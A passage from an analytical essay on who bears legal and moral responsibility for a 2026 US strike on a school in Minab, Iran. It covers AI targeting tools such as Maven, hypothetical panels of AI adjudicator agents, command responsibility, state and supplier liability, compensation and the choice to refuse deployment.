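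At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is plausible, since Claude runs inside another company's product on classified networks. It also means that a developer may be unable to learn from a disaster its model contributed to.

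### The cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to prevent and investigate civilian harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (May 2026) assessed how well the department had carried it out. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found progress until early 2025, including a steering committee and a new centre for civilian protection. After that, officials effectively began shutting down parts of the plan. Hegseth never announced a decision on proposals for major changes, but the Pentagon ended the programme's funding.

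Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the proposals included eliminating or greatly reducing the centre, and that the department asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. The top US commander for the war said the same week that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

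Just Security, a legal affairs site, concludes that the inspector general's evaluation shows the Pentagon breaking its own policy and federal law. Ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar charge in a July letter, The Intercept reported. Just Security also notes doubts about the inspector general's political independence, and a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that understates the damage.

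The evaluation began in 2024 and covers the whole programme, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the strike. Bloomberg's sources described a closer connection, saying that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from any such team reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have caught the error, though comparing the file with recent images would have been an obvious first step.

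### Prosecuting individuals

To convict someone of a war crime over the school, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person took part in the attack, that the building was civilian, and that the person had the state of mind the crime requires. This mental element is the hardest to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a naval building did not intend to attack a school, even if the belief was careless.

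Recklessness lies between carelessness and intent. A reckless person knows there is a serious risk of a wrongful result and takes it without justification. The UN mission found that the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but it probably isn't enough under the Rome Statute. The conduct the mission described could therefore be a crime before one court but not another. The mission's finding also rests on "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

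The mission also attributed this awareness to a country, whereas a criminal court needs to find it in a person. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but did not choose the target. The planners who chose it may never have seen the analyst's note. Taken together, what everyone knew is damning for the institution, but it may not make any one person guilty. If CNN's report is right, the best candidates for prosecution are the users who saw the warnings and carried on.

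A panel could divide this knowledge further. If agent 3 records the washing lines but the software shows the officer only a vote of two to one, no human knows about them. The officer can also say that two reviewers had cleared the target, which supports a defence of honest mistake. But a panel makes prosecution easier if the logs show that the officer opened agent 3's objection and approved the strike forty seconds later. Officers might therefore prefer a screen that shows them less. Many legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth like knowing it, but prosecutors would have to prove that the officer suspected something.

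Military law can punish faults less serious than war crimes. An American service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence, which carries a much lighter penalty. But that offense does not cover the people who wrote the panel's voting rule or cut the teams that might have checked the school, unless they breached a specific duty of their own.

Accountability is also difficult because few courts could hear a case. Human Rights Watch called for a war-crimes investigation within a week of the strike, and Sputnik reports that Iran is considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that might also expose Iran's own officials to prosecution. The UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity in the same report.

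### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. A prosecutor has to prove that:

1. The commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime.
2. The commander knew about the crime, or should have known.
3. The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish those who committed it.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, traces this doctrine to Articles 86 and 87 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the basic doctrine is also part of customary law, which binds every state.

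The first condition limits how far the doctrine applies to Minab. Several careless people can kill a school full of children without any of them committing a war crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a war crime, so the commander had no such crime to prevent or punish.

Replacing people with agents widens the gap. If a human legal adviser knowingly clears an unlawful strike on the warehouse, the adviser may be guilty of a crime, and a commander who ignored earlier signs of such conduct can be guilty too. If an adjudicator agent clears the same strike, there is no guilty subordinate, because software cannot have the required state of mind. Even if the commander had known for months that the agent was unreliable, a prosecutor would have to treat the commander's conduct as a separate offence and prove the commander's state of mind directly.

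The panel also makes it harder to decide what a commander "should have known". A commander who has read the test results knows that some approvals will be wrong but not which ones. That knowledge can create a duty to order more checks, but it does not prove that the commander knew anything about this warehouse.

Time limits add to the uncertainty. The Cove describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI recommendation from a coalition partner's system, and a legal officer who has thirty seconds to advise. It finds that Australia has published no standard for what a commander must do in that situation. Courts usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done in the circumstances, so if every commander gets ninety seconds, there is a danger that courts will start to see that limit as reasonable.

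The duty to punish requires someone to find out what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command that carried out the Minab attack, ordered the inquiry into it. The investigator came from outside the command, which was a sensible protection, but the inquiry is hard to judge while its report is secret.

Officials who shape policy from further away are harder to hold criminally responsible. The Rome Statute sets a more demanding test for civilian superiors than for military commanders. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An official who cut civilian-protection staff might know that mistakes would become more likely and still not be liable under this test.

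Armed forces can remove a commander without a criminal conviction. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that the US Navy can remove a captain for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep, because captains answer for how well their organisation works without them. The same approach would let an armed force remove a commander who used an untested panel, even if nobody committed a war crime. This is probably the most practical way to hold a commander to account for a bad procedure, though it depends on superiors who may have approved the procedure themselves.

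### State responsibility

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy to establish when the state's armed forces fire the missile, and a breach doesn't usually require proof of anyone's guilty mind. In Minab, the main question is whether the United States did everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and the UN mission found that it did not. A responsible state owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology.

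For a panel of AI agents, holding the state responsible works best, because the state answers for its forces whether an analyst, an agent or a voting rule caused the mistake. The state could still cite the approval of three agents as evidence that it had taken care, but that argument would be weak if all three had read the same outdated file.

AI may also raise the standard, because what is feasible depends on the available tools. Software that can compare a target file with recent images in seconds makes it harder to excuse skipping the comparison. Palantir's new functions suggest that such automated checks were possible, although they don't prove that Central Command could have had them in February.

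This route fails at enforcement. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. It later ended a treaty with Iran that had provided another basis for bringing cases. National courts usually give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. According to Sputnik, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, with some lawsuits already filed. Those suits will face serious obstacles unless they name defendants without immunity.

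Even if a claim succeeded, it would normally belong to the Iranian government, which would not have to pass all the money to the families. The claim also would not identify the American officials who made the mistakes.

### Developers and suppliers

Someone who sues a supplier usually has to prove that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the harm. In a suit over Maven, the plaintiff might argue that Palantir failed to warn users that the software did not check the age of its data. Palantir could answer that its contract left data quality to the government. Much would depend on what Palantir's training staff and its employees at Central Command told users, which is not public.

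Adding functions after an accident doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective. American courts generally refuse to admit such improvements as evidence of fault, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing dangerous products. The new functions could still be relevant if Palantir denied that a check was technically possible.

A panel of AI agents involves more suppliers. One company might provide the model, another the orchestrating agent and a third the images. Each can say that its part worked as described and that the combination caused the failure. If the models share errors because their developers trained them on similar data, the panel can fail even when no developer's product is worse than its competitors'. A plaintiff would do better to sue whoever assembled and tested the panel, but that may be the armed force itself.

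American law gives military suppliers further protection. A contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Claims over combat are even harder to win. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected both sets of claims, because Congress had not allowed suits over wartime combat and the court thought the same policy protected the contractors. The families in Minab would face that precedent if they sued Palantir or Anthropic in the United States.

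### Assigning responsibility before deployment

Filler argues that any accountability gap around military AI results from a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Technology only gives leaders a way to hide the choice, by passing a decision through so many scores and checks that it feels authorised by nobody in particular. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". His remedy is to assign responsibility along with authority:

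- Developers answer for foreseeable limits and biases in their designs.
- Operators answer for judging the context and using the system properly.
- Commanders answer for authorising its use.
- States answer for the laws and institutions that govern it.

Armed forces should deploy a system only if they can show these lines of responsibility in advance. A commander who cannot explain when the system is unreliable should not have the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Filler also distinguishes records from accountability. A log can show who approved a strike, but someone still has to hold that person accountable.

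The confusion over Maven supports this view. Central Command staff thought the software would catch outdated intelligence, and its maker thought that was the government's job. Machine learning did not make this confusion inevitable, because someone could have asked before the war who would check the age of each target file and recorded that person's name.

The Cove suggests that, before a commander authorises a strike, the operator should read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any doubts about its data, and the commander should acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The Cove also suggests that Australia consider repeating its legal review when a developer updates or replaces a model. These measures would give a later court better evidence of what the commander knew. They are proposals, though, and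 reading out four items would leave even less of the ninety-second allowance for thinking about them.

Filler's broader claim goes a little too far. Even a careful institution cannot foresee some harms, and an official who accepted a reasonable risk is not to blame for every bad result. Assigning roles also does not give people the means to perform them. An officer listed as responsible for checking 240 files a night would still be a moral crumple zone. The list therefore needs to include the person responsible for staffing, who in the Minab case might be much more senior than anyone in the targeting cell.

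Elke Schwarz, the political theorist who denies that machines can bear responsibility, is suspicious of this approach. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that work on "responsible AI" and "responsibility by design" mostly concerns how to make systems comply with the law. A lawful act can still be wrong, and an institution can complete a checklist without thinking about the people it may kill. Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and sees it as a relationship in which a person answers to others and treats them as human beings. She wants people to ask whether their present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

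Filler agrees with Schwarz that compliance is no substitute for judgement, which narrows their disagreement. But he presents "responsibility by design" as part of the solution, while Schwarz sees the phrase as a symptom of the problem. Filler's scheme mainly makes people answer to their superiors. The families in Minab are outside that hierarchy, so even a perfect chart of who reports to whom could leave them without an explanation.

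Schwarz is right about what the families are missing, but Minab is a poor argument for putting less effort into compliance. The law requires armed forces to verify targets, and the teams that might have enforced this were part of the compliance system that the Pentagon cut. Her criticism applies better to a strike that passes every legal test and still kills people for a trivial advantage. In a case like Minab, an armed force first needs Filler's assigned duties, but it also owes the victims a public answer, which those duties don't guarantee.

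### Paying without proving fault

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. This avoids arguments about who knew what, but the choice of who pays matters a great deal. Suppose officers working alone would wrongly strike ten civilian buildings a year, and a panel would reduce this to six. If the developer has to pay for every wrongful strike its panel approves, it pays for six and gets no credit for the four prevented, so it may raise its price or refuse to sell. If the state pays for every wrongful strike, buying the panel reduces its bill from ten strikes to six.

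There is a case for strict liability for the state, which could then recover money from a supplier that hid a defect. The state's incentive to take care may be weak, because taxpayers would pay and a ministry at war may care more about speed. Legislators would also have to decide whether the rule covers only mistaken strikes or also civilian deaths in lawful ones. If it covered only mistaken strikes, the victims' families might still have to prove that there was a mistake.

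Another proposal is for a senior officer to accept liability in advance, as in Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check". This could make the officer insist on better tests, and it would give victims a named person to hold responsible. However, it cannot supply the mental element of a crime, because accepting liability in advance does not mean the officer knew that a later target was a school. One officer also could not afford to compensate more than 150 families. The promise would work better as a condition of employment, requiring the officer to explain failures publicly and resign after serious ones.

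Governments can also compensate victims without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, without accepting legal liability. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan made smaller condolence payments, often of a few thousand dollars. A standing fund could pay families much sooner than they could win compensation in court, since it would need to establish only who died and whose weapon killed them. In the Minab case, some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours whose weapon had been used.

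But the airliner settlement took nearly eight years, and a government that won't admit it fired the missile is unlikely to open a fund for the victims. Money paid without an explanation can also look like an attempt to end questions. A fund should therefore be separate from any investigation, and families should be able to accept its money without giving up the right to sue.

### Refusing to deploy

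An armed force that cannot say who will answer for a panel's mistakes could decline to use it. Sparrow concluded that armed forces should refuse autonomous weapons for this reason, however accurate the weapons were. Filler objects that refusing also harms people. A human process might be more predictable and reliable but slower or less discriminating, while a tightly constrained AI system is more precise but less proven. In his view, a commander who keeps the human process in that case accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent, and neither choice would leave the commander blameless.

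The objection is sound if the system reduces civilian harm. There is no evidence yet that a panel of adjudicator agents does so, and an armed force that wants to use one should have to produce that evidence. A fair comparison should also include total civilian deaths. If headquarters uses the time saved to strike ten times as many targets, the total could rise even as each strike becomes safer. Evaluators would miss that increase if they tested only individual verdicts, but could find it by asking Schwarz's question about a more violent future.

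A unit could refuse only some uses of the panel. It could let the panel look for reasons to call off a strike but not count its approvals as verification. It could also bar the panel from judging any target whose file nobody has compared with recent images. In February 2026, that second rule might have taken the school off the first day's list, or at least made somebody look at the painted walls.
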